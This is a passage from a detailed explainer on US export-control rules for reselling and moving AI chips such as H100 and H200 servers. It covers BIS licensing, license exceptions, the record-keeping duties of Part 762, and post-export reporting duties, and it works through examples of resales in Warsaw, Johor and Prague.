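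According to the BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which makes it harder to predict how BIS will resolve these questions. TechSpot quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who took this as proof that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". If he is right, the agency that gave the cloud industry its earlier assurances must now apply a rule it did not want.

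While these questions remain unsettled, an operator with existing Chinese customers has to decide whether to apply for a license. If it applies, it will reveal to BIS whom it has been serving, on how many chips and perhaps since when. If BIS considers the original deliveries unlawful, the application could become evidence against the supplier or the operator. Continuing the service after 17 February without applying is also dangerous. Before applying, the operator should therefore review how it acquired the chips and what its supplier knew about the customers.

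## Getting permission to resell or move a chip

A company abroad that needs a license for a later sale can apply directly to BIS. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR on applications, only a person in the United States may apply to export goods from there. For a reexport, the American principal in the deal, the foreign principal, or an authorized agent in the United States may apply. The hosting company in Warsaw can therefore apply to sell its server to Malaysia without involving its American supplier. Part 748 does not specify who may apply for in-country transfers, but under BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, a company abroad can apply for a "reexport license" for those too.

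Applicants register for a company identification number, then file through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. A company that has made no more than one submission in the past twelve months can ask to file on paper.

A seller that doesn't know whether it needs a license, for example because a Chinese and a German company each own half of the buyer, can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Under BIS's *Part 750*, which covers application processing, the agency will answer within 30 days. BIS can also indicate whether it is likely to approve the sale, but a favorable opinion does not commit it to issuing a license.

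The application must give the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction. An applicant who is unsure whether someone counts as a party should list that person and explain their role. BIS also needs to know what the item is, the number of units, their value and how the end user will use them. If the applicant misrepresents or conceals a material fact, the license is void from the day BIS issued it.

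BIS warned in its *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) that vague phrases such as "including but not limited to" cause delays or extra conditions, because they suggest that the applicant has not settled the details. That is a serious problem for the Malaysian dealer that will not name its customers. The dealer could apply in its own name, and BIS normally keeps applications confidential. But the dealer would still have to name the customers to BIS, and the hosting company would need to see the license to know what it could ship and to whom.

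### What a license covers

A license covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application and any letters of explanation, and the license's conditions may narrow it further. BIS has printed a sentence to that effect on every license since 8 December 2014.

Suppose an American supplier gets a license to send four servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur, and two years later that company wants to sell them to another Malaysian firm. The original license authorized delivery to the first company for its own use. The resale is an in-country transfer to a party that BIS never reviewed, so it needs a separate license or a license exception.

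If a license doesn't mention resale, that doesn't mean resale is allowed. BIS used to add a condition against resale or transfer without US approval, but dropped it from general use in 2014 as redundant, explaining that a license does not authorize resale unless the applicant specifically asked for it.

A supplier that expects a resale can name the later buyer in its first license application. Under § 750.7(c), the ultimate consignee and the approved end users may transfer the goods among themselves without a new application if the license lists each of them by name and location. A license condition can prevent this if it limits such transfers, or if it was written for the consignee and the next user cannot meet it. If the supplier had named both Malaysian companies at the start, the later sale could have gone ahead under the first license, provided the parties completed it while that license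 was valid, which is generally four years.

The license also limits the number of units and their total value. A licensee exporting from the United States may usually exceed the value by up to 10 percent, but as worded, this tolerance does not cover reexports. Prices for used servers can change quickly, so a seller in Warsaw should apply for a value that leaves room for the price to rise. If the price falls, the seller does not need to amend the license.

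If a company on a BIS license only changes its name, BIS can approve the new name through an advisory opinion. If the company has a new owner, BIS treats this as a material change, and the licensee should submit a new application. This treatment is stricter than the definition of an in-country transfer, which does not address whether a company with a new parent is a new end user. A supplier that still has licensed servers to deliver should therefore ask the buyer to report any change of ownership before each shipment.

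A seller abroad also cannot take over another company's license. BIS allows a license to be transferred only if it is for exports from the United States, only once, and only to someone under US jurisdiction. BIS can also revoke any license without notice and order the return of goods in transit.

### What binds the next buyer

The licensee must inform the other parties of the license's scope and give them, in writing, the conditions that apply to each of them. BIS began requiring licensees to pass on conditions in July 2000, and BIS (2004) specified that they must do so in writing. The recipient must acknowledge the conditions in writing only if the license requires it, although a careful supplier will ask for a signature anyway.

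A license condition binds the parties named in the license, and breaking it violates the EAR. BIS may also attach a "rider", which explains or repeats a rule without adding a requirement. A company that has read a rider cannot easily claim later that it did not know the rule.

License conditions do not automatically pass to each new owner. If the company in Kuala Lumpur sells the servers under a second license, BIS can set new conditions for the buyer, which the new licensee must pass on. If the company sells without a required license, the old conditions do not bind the buyer directly, because the original license does not name the buyer. But the EAR still restrict what the buyer may do with the servers, because the sale was unlawful.

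Under § 750.7(i), conditions also stop binding the licensee and the consignee once the goods become eligible for a license exception or no longer need a license. If BIS took Malaysia off its list, a Malaysian company might be free of conditions it had accepted in 2027. The servers would remain subject to the EAR, so the company would still need a license to send them to China.

BIS's *Destination control statement and other information furnished to consignees* also requires exporters to print a notice on the commercial invoice when they ship goods on the Commerce Control List, with exceptions for baggage and gifts. The notice identifies the goods as "authorized for export only to the country of ultimate destination" and for the consignee or end users on the invoice. It warns against reselling the chips to anyone else, even after they are built into another product, without US approval, unless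 US law otherwise allows it.

The statement informs the buyer of limits already in the EAR and adds no new ones. A company in Warsaw that received it with an H100 server in 2024 may still sell the server to a Polish buyer if the sale needs no license. But the company would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about US resale controls.

The rule requires the exporter, meaning the party shipping from the United States, to print the statement. Under that wording, a Taiwanese factory sending chips straight to Singapore does not have to print it, and neither does the hosting company when it sells its server, so later buyers may never see it. Copying the statement onto a resale invoice takes little effort and gives the buyer notice, but it does not replace a required license.

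For some applications, the consignee also signs a certification about the goods. Under § 748.1, the certifications in BIS's forms are part of the EAR, so a consignee that signs one makes a commitment under the EAR as well as a promise to its supplier.

| | Company named on the license | Later buyer not named on it |
|---|---|---|
| The EAR themselves | Binding | Binding on its own reexports and in-country transfers |
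| License conditions | Binding, if they apply to that company | Not directly binding, though a new license may add its own |
| Destination control statement | Notice of existing limits | Notice only, if the buyer receives it |
| Consignee certification | Binding on a company that signed | Not binding unless the buyer signs one |

### How long BIS may take

BIS must decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days of registering it. Other departments can review it too, and for AI chips the Departments of Defense and State have the most obvious interest, because both review items that BIS controls for regional stability. A department that gives no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the application goes up through three committees, the last of them at cabinet level. The deadlines for each step and each appeal add up to the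 full period:

9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90 days

The first 9 days are for BIS's initial check and the next 30 for the other departments. The remaining 51 cover the committees' decisions and the time allowed for appeals.

The calendar time can be much longer because the clock stops during some steps, such as waiting for an applicant's answers, seeking assurances from a foreign government or carrying out a qualifying pre-license check. In a pre-license check, US officials examine the buyer before BIS decides. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account.

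Data centers that already serve restricted customers need a license by 17 February 2027, but they may not get a decision by then. If BIS registers an application on 15 December, its 90 days run until 15 March, almost a month after the deadline. Only an application registered on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, would be sure of a decision in time, and only if the 90-day count was never paused.

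When BIS intends to refuse an application, it writes to the applicant with its reasons and any changes that might alter the decision. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day after the letter, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. A seller with a buyer waiting may prefer to negotiate during the 20-day response period, for example by reducing the number of chips or dropping one of the end users.

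### How BIS decides

BIS publishes its starting position for different kinds of applications. A presumption of denial means that the applicant must overcome an expected refusal. In a case-by-case review, BIS starts without that presumption but may still refuse. The main policies for a chip such as the H100 or H200 are:

| Proposed transaction | Starting position |
|---|---|
| From the United States to a user in China or Macau | Case by case, if the applicant meets the conditions of January 2026 |
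| From a third country to China or Macau | Presumption of denial |
| Between two companies in China | Presumption of denial |
| To a Chinese-owned company in Warsaw or Singapore | Presumption of denial |
| To or within the five countries added in November 2026, for a buyer with no restricted parent | Case by case, as EconoTimes reported |
| To a data center whose service to restricted customers exceeds the threshold | Case by case |

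The presumption of denial also applies to other D:5 countries, such as Venezuela, even for exports from the United States. The January policy does not cover ordinary buyers in D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, such as Kazakhstan. An applicant there should check the current § 742.6(b)(10).

These policies treat buying and renting differently. A group from Shenzhen that wants to buy H100s for its own data center in Singapore faces a presumption of denial. If a Singaporean operator wants to rent the same chips to that group, BIS reviews the request case by case under the data center control, even if the rental exceeds the threshold. BIS may refuse both, but the group's chances look better if it rents.

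### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a case-by-case review for China and Macau. It covers chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out and that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how quickly a chip can move data to and from its memory. It often limits how fast a chip can run a large AI model, so a chip with a modest TPP and very fast memory can still be valuable.

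BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Approximate figures from the manufacturers' specifications show how they compare with an older chip and a newer one:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia GB300 (each chip) | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

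The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory. The MI325X is so close to the TPP limit that a slightly faster version would exceed it.

The applicant must describe the recipient's customer screening and certify that exports to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips for them. It must also report how many units have gone to commercial customers in the United States. Before export, an independent laboratory based in the United States must test the chips there, although it may test a sample from each batch. If an application includes neither the certification nor a commitment to submit it before export, the presumption of denial applies.

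BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year. It estimates that the general application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, which almost certainly doesn't include the time to collect the sales and supply data these applications need.

The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. Morrison Foerster lists no change to this limit among the effects of the November 2026 rule. A Malaysian company that wants to sell used H200s to a user in Shanghai therefore faces a presumption of denial, even if BIS has approved the same user to receive the same model from an American supplier. The Shanghai user faces the same presumption if it later wants to sell its licensed chips to a neighboring company, unless the original license named both companies and allowed the transfer.

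Under the same rule, the Japanese firm that wants to sell H100s to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore faces a presumption of denial. Its chips are below both limits, but the sale is a reexport and the buyer is outside China. Even an American exporter would face that presumption because of the buyer's location. A Shenzhen group therefore has a better chance of getting an H200 delivered to Shenzhen than to its subsidiary in Singapore.

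BIS gave no separate reason for excluding reexports. One of its main concerns was that production for China could use factory capacity needed for American orders, but this hardly applies to used chips. The exclusion does make the testing requirement easier to enforce, since every eligible chip has to pass through the United States. It also denies an easier route to dealers who stockpile chips abroad hoping to sell them to China.

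An owner could try to use the easier policy by sending its chips back to the United States, which is not a reexport, and having an American exporter apply from there. The January rule does not limit the policy to new chips. But the route is probably impractical for most resellers, because the exporter would need the manufacturer's sales figures and evidence about factory capacity, which Nvidia has little reason to share with a competitor selling used H200s.

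### Exceptions to the license requirement

A seller does not have to apply for a license if a license exception covers the transaction. For controlled AI chips, § 740.2(a)(9) allows only a short list of exceptions. The few exceptions available for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad are on that list, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

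The list has changed repeatedly. The AI Diffusion Rule revised two exceptions written for AI chips, NAC and ACA, and added three more, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The November 2026 rule kept one of the additions, ACM, and removed several other exceptions. The main exceptions work broadly as follows, but a seller should read their current terms before each shipment:

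| Exception | What it allows |
|---|---|
| NAC (Notified Advanced Computing) | Reexports of eligible chips to Macau, D:5 countries and companies based there, after advance notice to BIS |
| ACA (Advanced Computing Authorized) | Reexports and in-country transfers of eligible chips in D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, without advance notice |
| ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing) | Reexports and in-country transfers between companies that develop, make or store the chips, but not to companies based in Macau or D:5 countries |
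| RPL (Servicing and Replacement of Parts and Equipment) | Reexports of one-for-one replacement parts and of repaired equipment |
| GOV (Governments) | Certain shipments to or for US government agencies |
| TSU (Technology and Software Unrestricted) | Certain software and technology needed to operate lawfully supplied equipment, and software corrections |

NAC and ACA cover the weaker 3A090.b chips and more powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as some gaming graphics cards. Neither exception covers powerful data-center chips such as the H100.

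ACM can help a Taiwanese chipmaker send accelerators to a factory in Malaysia that builds them into servers. It does not cover selling a finished server to a company that will use the server for its own business, so ACM would not help the company in Johor sell to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur.

RPL is more likely to apply if the Johor company wants to send its faulty accelerator to a repair depot in Singapore. The company has to show that each trip meets the exception's terms and that no condition on an earlier license prohibits it. The exception covers repairs but not upgrades, so the depot could not use it to replace a broken H100 with an H200.

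## Records that must be kept, and for how long

When the company in Johor sends its faulty accelerator to Singapore under RPL, BIS does not approve the shipment beforehand. If an official later asks about it, the company will have to show from its own records that the depot repaired the chip without upgrading it. Part 762 of the EAR sets out which records a company must keep. The company must normally keep them for five years from the last export, resale or other qualifying event it knows about.

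### Who must keep them

The duty to keep records applies to anyone "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" who takes part in a covered transaction as principal or agent, such as an American supplier or its freight forwarder. It also applies to anyone, in the United States or abroad, whom another provision of the EAR requires to keep records. BIS's list of such provisions includes those on RPL, ACM, de minimis calculations and license conditions, so the company in Johor has to keep its repair records.

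The duty to keep records is less certain for the hosting company in Warsaw if it sells its server to a Polish neighbor and needs no license. It then has no exception to document and no license conditions to pass on. Part 762 does not define who is subject to US jurisdiction. BIS argued in 2008 that its jurisdiction follows the item, but jurisdiction over a server does not clearly extend to its owner. The hosting company would gain little from going without records, because its file on the buyer's ownership is its best evidence that the sale needed no license.

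A foreign buyer may also have to keep records of the original shipment. A Census Bureau rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, requires all parties to an export from the United States to keep the shipping documents for five years from the export date. The rule expressly includes the foreign principal party, which is usually the buyer.

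### Which transactions count

Part 762 covers exports from the United States and any "known" reexport, in-country transfer, transshipment or diversion of the exported items. It also covers all other transactions subject to the EAR, so it applies even to a server that went from Taiwan to Mexico to Warsaw without entering the United States.

Older copies of the section omit in-country transfers, including the March 2020 text on omb.report, a website that republishes federal paperwork filings. BIS has amended the section only once since then, in September 2022. A company using an old checklist could therefore keep its records of sales to other countries but discard those of in-country transfers.

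Companies must also keep records of negotiations, even those that fail. They need not keep a preliminary inquiry they declined, unless a reasonably prudent exporter would have thought the proposed deal likely to lead to a violation. For example, if the dealer in Malaysia asks only for a price and the hosting company declines, the company need not keep either message. It should keep the exchange if the dealer asks for the server to be sent to Malaysia under a false description, even if it refuses.

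### Documents and their form

Required records include contracts, correspondence, notes, memoranda, invitations to bid, books of account, financial records, and BIS notices refusing an application or returning it without action. A general entry adds other records about covered transactions, such as a chart of the buyer's parent companies.

Part 762 exempts 36 types of records from its retention requirements, including sales summaries, packing material certificates and most warranty certificates. A company does not have to keep copies of documents it filed through SNAP-R, but it must still keep the correspondence and other records supporting them.

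Companies must keep originals in the form in which they received or created them, so an email can remain an email. A company that wants to scan paper documents and discard them has to meet stricter conditions:

- The scans must be legible, include both sides of each page and be printable.
- The system must preserve the first image unaltered and record every later change, who made it and when.
- The company must have written procedures for operating the system and checking its quality.
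- It must be able to find all the records of a transaction by a party's name, a country connected with the deal or a reference number on an original document.

An ordinary shared folder would fail the second condition because any employee can replace a file without leaving a trace. A small reseller may find it easier to keep the paper records.

### When BIS can ask

BIS can ask to inspect and copy required records without paying for them, and Part 762 does not require it to suspect a violation first. In the United States, BIS encourages voluntary cooperation, but if a company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it.

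A company abroad that must keep records must also produce them on request. Part 762 does not mention subpoenas or court enforcement for companies abroad, or address cases where local privacy or secrecy law forbids disclosure. BIS would have to rely more on its power to restrict the company's future supplies.

Once BIS or another government agency has asked for a record, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission. The ban applies even if the request was informal, and it continues after the five-year retention period ends. An employee who takes a call from an export control officer should therefore tell whoever runs the company's deletion schedule.

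### How the five years run

Under § 762.6, the period for an ordinary chip sale runs from the latest of these events:

- the export of the item from the United States
- any known reexport, in-country transfer, transshipment or diversion of it
- any other termination of the transaction

A company that knows an item has been resold must therefore keep its older records of that item for longer. The aviation trade association ASA warned its members about this in *Record Keeping for Exports* (2017). An exporter that ships to an overseas broker may have to count the retention period from the day the broker reexports the goods. If a customer sends goods back, the exporter should count from the return. The same reading would apply to a supplier that sells AI servers to a dealer in Singapore and knows when the dealer ships them on.

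Part 762 does not define a "known" resale. If the EAR's general definition of knowledge applies, awareness of a high probability of resale is enough. A supplier asked to transfer a warranty to a new owner would have that awareness, but one that hears nothing after delivery would not, and Part 762 does not require it to ask. Suppliers that stay in touch with their customers therefore have to keep records longer than those that lose contact.

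### One server, two resales

Suppose an American supplier exports a server to the hosting company in Warsaw on 10 March 2024. On 1 September 2026 the hosting company sells it to a firm in Prague and tells the supplier. On 15 May 2029 the Prague firm sells it to a company in Almaty, Kazakhstan, without telling either of them. If Part 762 applies to all of them, the periods are:

| Party | Latest event it knows of | Must keep its records until |
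|---|---|---|
| American freight forwarder that handled only the export | Export, 10 March 2024 | 10 March 2029 |
| American supplier | First resale, 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2031 |
| Hosting company in Warsaw | First resale, 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2031 |
| Firm in Prague | Second resale, 15 May 2029 | 15 May 2034 |
| Company in Almaty | Second resale, 15 May 2029 | 15 May 2034 |

The Prague firm must also keep its 2026 purchase contract until 2034, because both sales involve the same server. If the hosting company had not told the supplier about the first resale, the supplier could have destroyed its file on 10 March 2029, two months before the server went to Kazakhstan.

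If the company in Almaty asks the supplier for technical support in 2030, the supplier then knows about the second resale, and its retention period extends to 15 May 2034. The five years run from the date of that resale, not from the day the supplier learned of it. If the request comes in 2032, the supplier may already have lawfully destroyed the file. Part 762 does not require it to recreate lost records, but a supplier that still has them should keep them until 2034.

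### Comparison with other time limits

The Export Control Reform Act, as Congress passed it in 2018, contains no limitation period, so the general federal periods apply. The government has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty and five years to bring most criminal charges. If the exporter's own shipment in March 2024 was unlawful, both five-year periods end in March 2029, as does the minimum period for keeping records.

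An earlier owner's record-keeping period can end before the deadline for penalizing a later owner's violation. If the 2029 sale to Kazakhstan needed a license and the Prague firm did not get one, the government has until 15 May 2034 to seek a civil penalty. The supplier and the hosting company may have destroyed their records in September 2031. For more than two and a half years after that, investigators could still bring a case against the Prague firm but might have no documents from earlier owners showing how it got the server.

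A foreign seller can also face penalties after five years. The civil time limit in 28 U.S.C. § 2462 depends on whether the offender or the property is found in the United States during that period, so BIS could argue that it does not protect a Prague firm that has never had a presence there. In criminal cases, a court can suspend the time limit for up to three years while prosecutors seek evidence abroad. A foreign reseller therefore has reason to keep records of a doubtful sale for longer than Part 762 requires.

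The Census Bureau's *Record Retention* (2013) told exporters that Census, BIS and State Department rules all required them to keep records for five years. At the time, the Treasury Department also required five years for sanctions records, but it has required ten since 12 March 2025. Treasury made the change to match the limitation period for violations of the main sanctions laws, which Congress doubled in April 2024.

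An American supplier that ships a server under a Treasury sanctions license must keep the file for ten years, even if five would satisfy BIS. Companies whose sales sometimes involve sanctions may find it simpler to keep everything for ten years than to sort their files by agency.

The five-year retention period can also end before the equipment's useful life does. In their annual reports for 2024, Meta extended the estimated useful life of certain servers to 5.5 years, and Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. These are accounting estimates, and a server can keep working after its book value reaches zero. On Meta's estimate, the accounting life of a server exported in March 2024 would end in September 2029. If its first owner resold it then, the exporter could have destroyed its records six months earlier.

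### Changes in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists Part 762 among the ten parts of the EAR that the November 2026 rule amends. The rule probably changes Part 762's list of recordkeeping duties found elsewhere in the regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule had also amended Part 762 (Federal Register, 2025), and in August 2026 the list still included AIA, ACM and LPP, three license exceptions from that rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described all three in *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. AIA was for shipments to 18 allies and partners, and LPP was for limited amounts of computing power.

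The November rule kept ACM but not AIA or LPP, so the references to those two exceptions have probably been removed. A company that used either one still could not discard its records early, because the general duty to keep records of transactions subject to the EAR does not depend on the list. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's overview mentions a change to the five-year period, but a company setting up a new filing system should still check the current § 762.2 and § 762.6.

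### What the files leave out

Each party has to keep only the records that it made or obtained. In the example above, the supplier's records end with the Prague firm, and the company in Almaty may have nothing older than its own purchase contract. Part 762 does not require a seller to give its records to the next owner or send them to a central register. To reconstruct the server's history, BIS would have to find each owner and ask for its records before the retention period ends. If one owner has closed down or refuses to answer, that can leave a gap in the history.

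The August 2026 text of Part 762 does not require anyone to record the serial numbers of AI chips, although these would make a company's records easier to connect. It requires serial numbers only for certain firearms, along with the make, model and caliber. If an invoice happens to include a server's serial number, the company must keep the invoice. A warranty certificate might also link a particular machine to its owner, but BIS exempts companies from keeping these certificates for chips, while requiring them to keep those for certain firearms whose owners are abroad. BIS could still require serial numbers as a condition of an individual license.

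A server's serial number may not identify the chips inside it. If the owner of a server in Warsaw removes its eight H100s, sells them separately and keeps the chassis, a file that lists only the chassis number would not show that the chips had moved.

There can be even fewer records of remote use. Suppose the company in Lisbon rents its customer in Beijing 700 H100s, just below the data center threshold. It would need usage logs to prove that the customer never had more, but Part 762 does not expressly require it to create them. Even if the company creates them, it is unclear whether it must keep them, because a rental below the threshold may not be a regulated transfer. If it deletes the logs after 90 days to save storage, it may be unable to answer BIS's questions a year later.

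## What must be reported after the first export, and what need not be

Each owner keeps the records that Part 762 requires and hands them over when an official asks. Companies must send information to the US government without being asked in only a few situations. The broadest of these reporting duties covers goods leaving the United States, and no general rule requires the same information when a chip later changes hands abroad.

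### The export filing

Under § 758.1 of the EAR and the Census Bureau's trade rules, an American supplier or its agent normally has to file Electronic Export Information through an online government system before a server leaves the country. This requirement generally applies to goods worth more than $2,500 and to goods of any value that need a license. An H100 server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it exceeds the threshold. Most shipments to Canada are exempt if they need no license.

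In the filing, the supplier gives the ultimate consignee's name and address, the destination, the quantity, the value, the ECCN and any license number. It also marks the consignee as a direct consumer, a government entity, a reseller or another type of buyer. Officials can therefore see that a server went to a dealer, but not who bought it from the dealer. The standard filing has no field for AI chips' serial numbers.

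The supplier must correct a filing that turns out to be wrong, for example if the server went to Dubai instead of Warsaw. The supplier does not have to update an accurate filing when the buyer in Warsaw sells the server two years later.

The hosting company in Warsaw files nothing comparable when it sells the server, whether the buyer is in Warsaw or Prague. BIS's reporting to other governments has the same gap. Under *Special Reporting and Notification*, part 743 of the EAR, the agency takes its figures on conventional arms from export filings and "does not submit reports for reexports or transfers (in-country)". The same part requires exporters to report certain sensitive goods twice a year under the Wassenaar Arrangement, but expressly excludes reexports.

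A server can also reach its first owner abroad without a US export filing. If a Taiwanese factory sends chips to Mexico and a factory there sends the finished server straight to Warsaw, nothing leaves the United States, so no US filing shows where the server went. If the owner later sends it to the United States for repair, the shipment back to Warsaw is an export and normally needs a filing, which may be the US government's first record of the machine.

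### Other duties to inform the government

Besides the new report on American-owned buyers in five countries, these duties matter most for AI chips:

| Duty | Who must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| License application | Whoever seeks the license | Before the transaction |
| Reporting condition in a license | The party to which the condition applies | As the license specifies |
| Notice of a changed statement | Whoever made the statement to the government | Immediately, in writing |
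| Notice under License Exception NAC | Exporter or reexporter | Before shipment |
| Report on high-performance computers | Exporter | By the end of the month after export |
| Report on chips for authorized designers | Chip fabricator | Within 30 days after each quarter |

BIS learns from a license application who plans to sell what to whom, but not whether the sale took place. For a shipment from the United States, officials can match the license number in the export filing to the license. A licensed sale of a server from Johor to Kuala Lumpur produces no such filing, so BIS may not know whether the server changed hands unless the license required a report.

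BIS can add a reporting condition to an individual license and ask for delivery dates, quantities or serial numbers. Each company has to read its own license to find out what it must report and when. Because license conditions do not automatically pass to new owners, the reports can stop after the next sale.

Under § 764.2(g) of the EAR, a company's statements to BIS in connection with a license or an export remain in effect, and the company must notify BIS if a material fact or intention changes. Suppose a Malaysian company tells BIS that it will run four servers for its own software, then decides before delivery to sell two of them. It must report the change even if its license contains no reporting condition.

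The provision sets no end date. It is unclear whether a company that used its servers as promised for two years must tell BIS when it decides to sell them. The company could argue that it has already carried out its stated intention. The question matters most when the resale needs no license, because a company that has to apply for a new license will disclose the sale anyway.

Under the procedure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in 2023, companies using License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) give advance notice through SNAP-R, the agency's online filing system, and BIS has 25 days to respond. When BIS separated NAC from License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) in 2024, it described NAC as covering exports and reexports, not in-country transfers. A dealer in Singapore that sends eligible gaming cards to Shanghai therefore has to give notice,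 but the buyer does not have to file a second NAC notice to resell them within Shanghai.

Section 743.2 comes closest to requiring a record that would help trace a server. It covers exports of high-performance computers to countries in Computer Tier 3, and measures their speed in 64-bit calculations. A server with eight H100s can perform more than 500 trillion such calculations a second, which probably exceeds the threshold. The exporter must give BIS the end user's name and contact details, the carrier, and the model and serial numbers. The report for an export on 10 March is due by 30 April.

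The reporting duty in § 743.2 extends to parts that enhance a computer already abroad, so an American supplier that sends more accelerators for such a computer may have to report them. If the owner buys the same accelerators from a dealer in another foreign country, § 743.2 requires no report, because it applies only to exporters.

### The chipmakers' reports

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a quarterly reporting requirement for "front-end fabricators", the factories that make the circuits on a silicon wafer. The report covers 3A090.a chips that the fabricator makes for an "authorized" designer. These include certain advanced chips that BIS presumes fall under 3A090.a unless the companies involved can rebut the presumption. As of March 2026, Section 743.9 did not require companies that package chips to file a report of their own.

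In its quarterly report, the fabricator names the designer and lists each product it sold to the designer that quarter, with the number of units and, if known, the model number. The report for November 2026 through January 2027 is due by 2 March 2027. The fabricator emails it to BIS with a vetting form of 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer, including whether the designer lacks a website, is paying more than the market price or has refused to answer questions about end users. The fabricator must explain how it resolved each "yes".

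These reports cover reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports, so they can include a sale between two companies in Taiwan. But they do not cover the designer's later sales. If a fabricator sells 10,000 chips to a Japanese designer, BIS learns the quantity but not that the designer later sold 3,000 of them to a cloud company in Singapore. A reseller does not have to complete the vetting form, though the form's questions are a useful free checklist. For the Malaysian dealer that will not name its customers, at least one answer would be "yes".

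Even at this stage, the reports may omit some of the best-known chips. A fabricator need not report sales to a designer that is both "authorized" and on BIS's separate list of "approved" designers. Nvidia was on the first approved list in January 2025, so if it also counts as authorized, fabricators need not report its chips.

The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption for designers in destinations where AI chips require a license. Fabricators may have to apply for licenses for some of these designers, and BIS would then learn of the sales from the applications. The rule also amended part 743, so fabricators should check the current § 743.9 before filing.

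### Sales to American companies in the five countries

Section 743.10, added in November 2026, applies to ordinary resales. It sets out the reports that the exclusion for American-owned recipients in the five countries depends on.

The duty falls on whoever makes the sale or shipment, as Morrison Foerster describes it, so it covers later resales that rely on the exclusion. On that reading, the American-owned data center in Johor would have these duties:

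| What happens to its server | Destination-based license? | § 743.10 report? |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives from the United States | No | Yes, by the exporter, in addition to the export filing |
| It arrives from a Malaysian seller | No | Yes, by that seller |
| The data center sells it to another American-owned company in Malaysia | No | Yes, by the data center |
| The data center sells it to a Malaysian-owned company | Yes | No, because the exclusion does not apply |
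| The data center sends it to its own site in Thailand | No | Yes, because this is a reexport to a listed country |
| The data center moves it to another of its sites in Malaysia for the same work | No | No, because there is no transfer |
| The data center sells it to a company in Poland | No | No, because Poland is not one of the five |
| The American parent sells its shares in the data center to a Malaysian group | Probably not | Probably not, because the end user stays the same |

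The reports therefore record a server's arrival more reliably than its departure. After the sale to Poland, the government's latest record could still place the server in Johor. The share sale is a more serious problem, because the company that runs the server now belongs to a company that could not have received it under the exclusion. An official who relied on the old report would think the server still belonged to an American group.

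The timing of the reports is less clear. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, describes them as monthly but gives 1 December 2026 as both the start of the first reporting cycle and the first deadline. If it was the deadline, a Malaysian company that delivered a server to an American-owned buyer on 24 November had one week to report. If the first cycle only began on 1 December, the report would be due later, or the November delivery might fall outside the first cycle.

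A seller with a delivery between 19 and 30 November should ask BIS at once which date applies, rather than wait until the end of December. Missing the report could make the sale itself unlicensed. The seller also has to remember to file the report after delivery, when the payment has arrived and the server is gone.

The rule's summary does not list the required fields or the recipient, so sellers have to get both from § 743.10. Judging by the fabricators' report, they should at least have ready the names and addresses of both parties, the model and the quantity. They will also need evidence of where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

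### Disclosing a violation

Voluntary self-disclosure is a separate procedure under § 764.5 of the EAR. A company that believes it has broken the rules can tell BIS, usually in the hope of a lighter penalty, but the section does not require it to. For example, the seller in Johor must file its § 743.10 report, but if it forgets, it can choose whether to disclose the failure to BIS.

The EAR also contain no general duty to report someone else's violation. Suppose the hosting company lawfully sells its server to a firm in Prague and reads a year later that the firm shipped it to Shenzhen without a license. If the hosting company made no statements to BIS about the sale, it need not send BIS the article. But now that it knows about the shipment, it needs to be careful about supplying the Prague firm again or helping to service the server.

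### Three resales

Suppose that in December 2026, two companies in Johor and the hosting company in Warsaw each sell an identical used server with eight H100s. None of the buyers has a parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and no license exception applies.

| Sale | How the US government hears of it | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Johor to a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur | License application | The parties, the item, the value and the planned use, before the sale |
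| Johor to an American-owned data center in Malaysia | § 743.10 report | That the seller relied on the exclusion, with the details the section requires |
| Warsaw to a Polish-owned company in Warsaw | It does not | Nothing |

All three are in-country transfers of the same equipment. The first seller has to wait for an answer, while the second can deliver and report. The third has checked its buyer and kept the results on file, but the government won't see them unless BIS asks. If the new Polish owner sells the server to a firm in Berlin, and that firm sells it to one in Tokyo, both sales are reexports, and neither seller necessarily has to file a report. If a fourth owner then sent the server to China unlawfully, the government's latest record might be the original export filing. If the server came from Mexico, the government might have no record of it.

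### Whether BIS should ask for more

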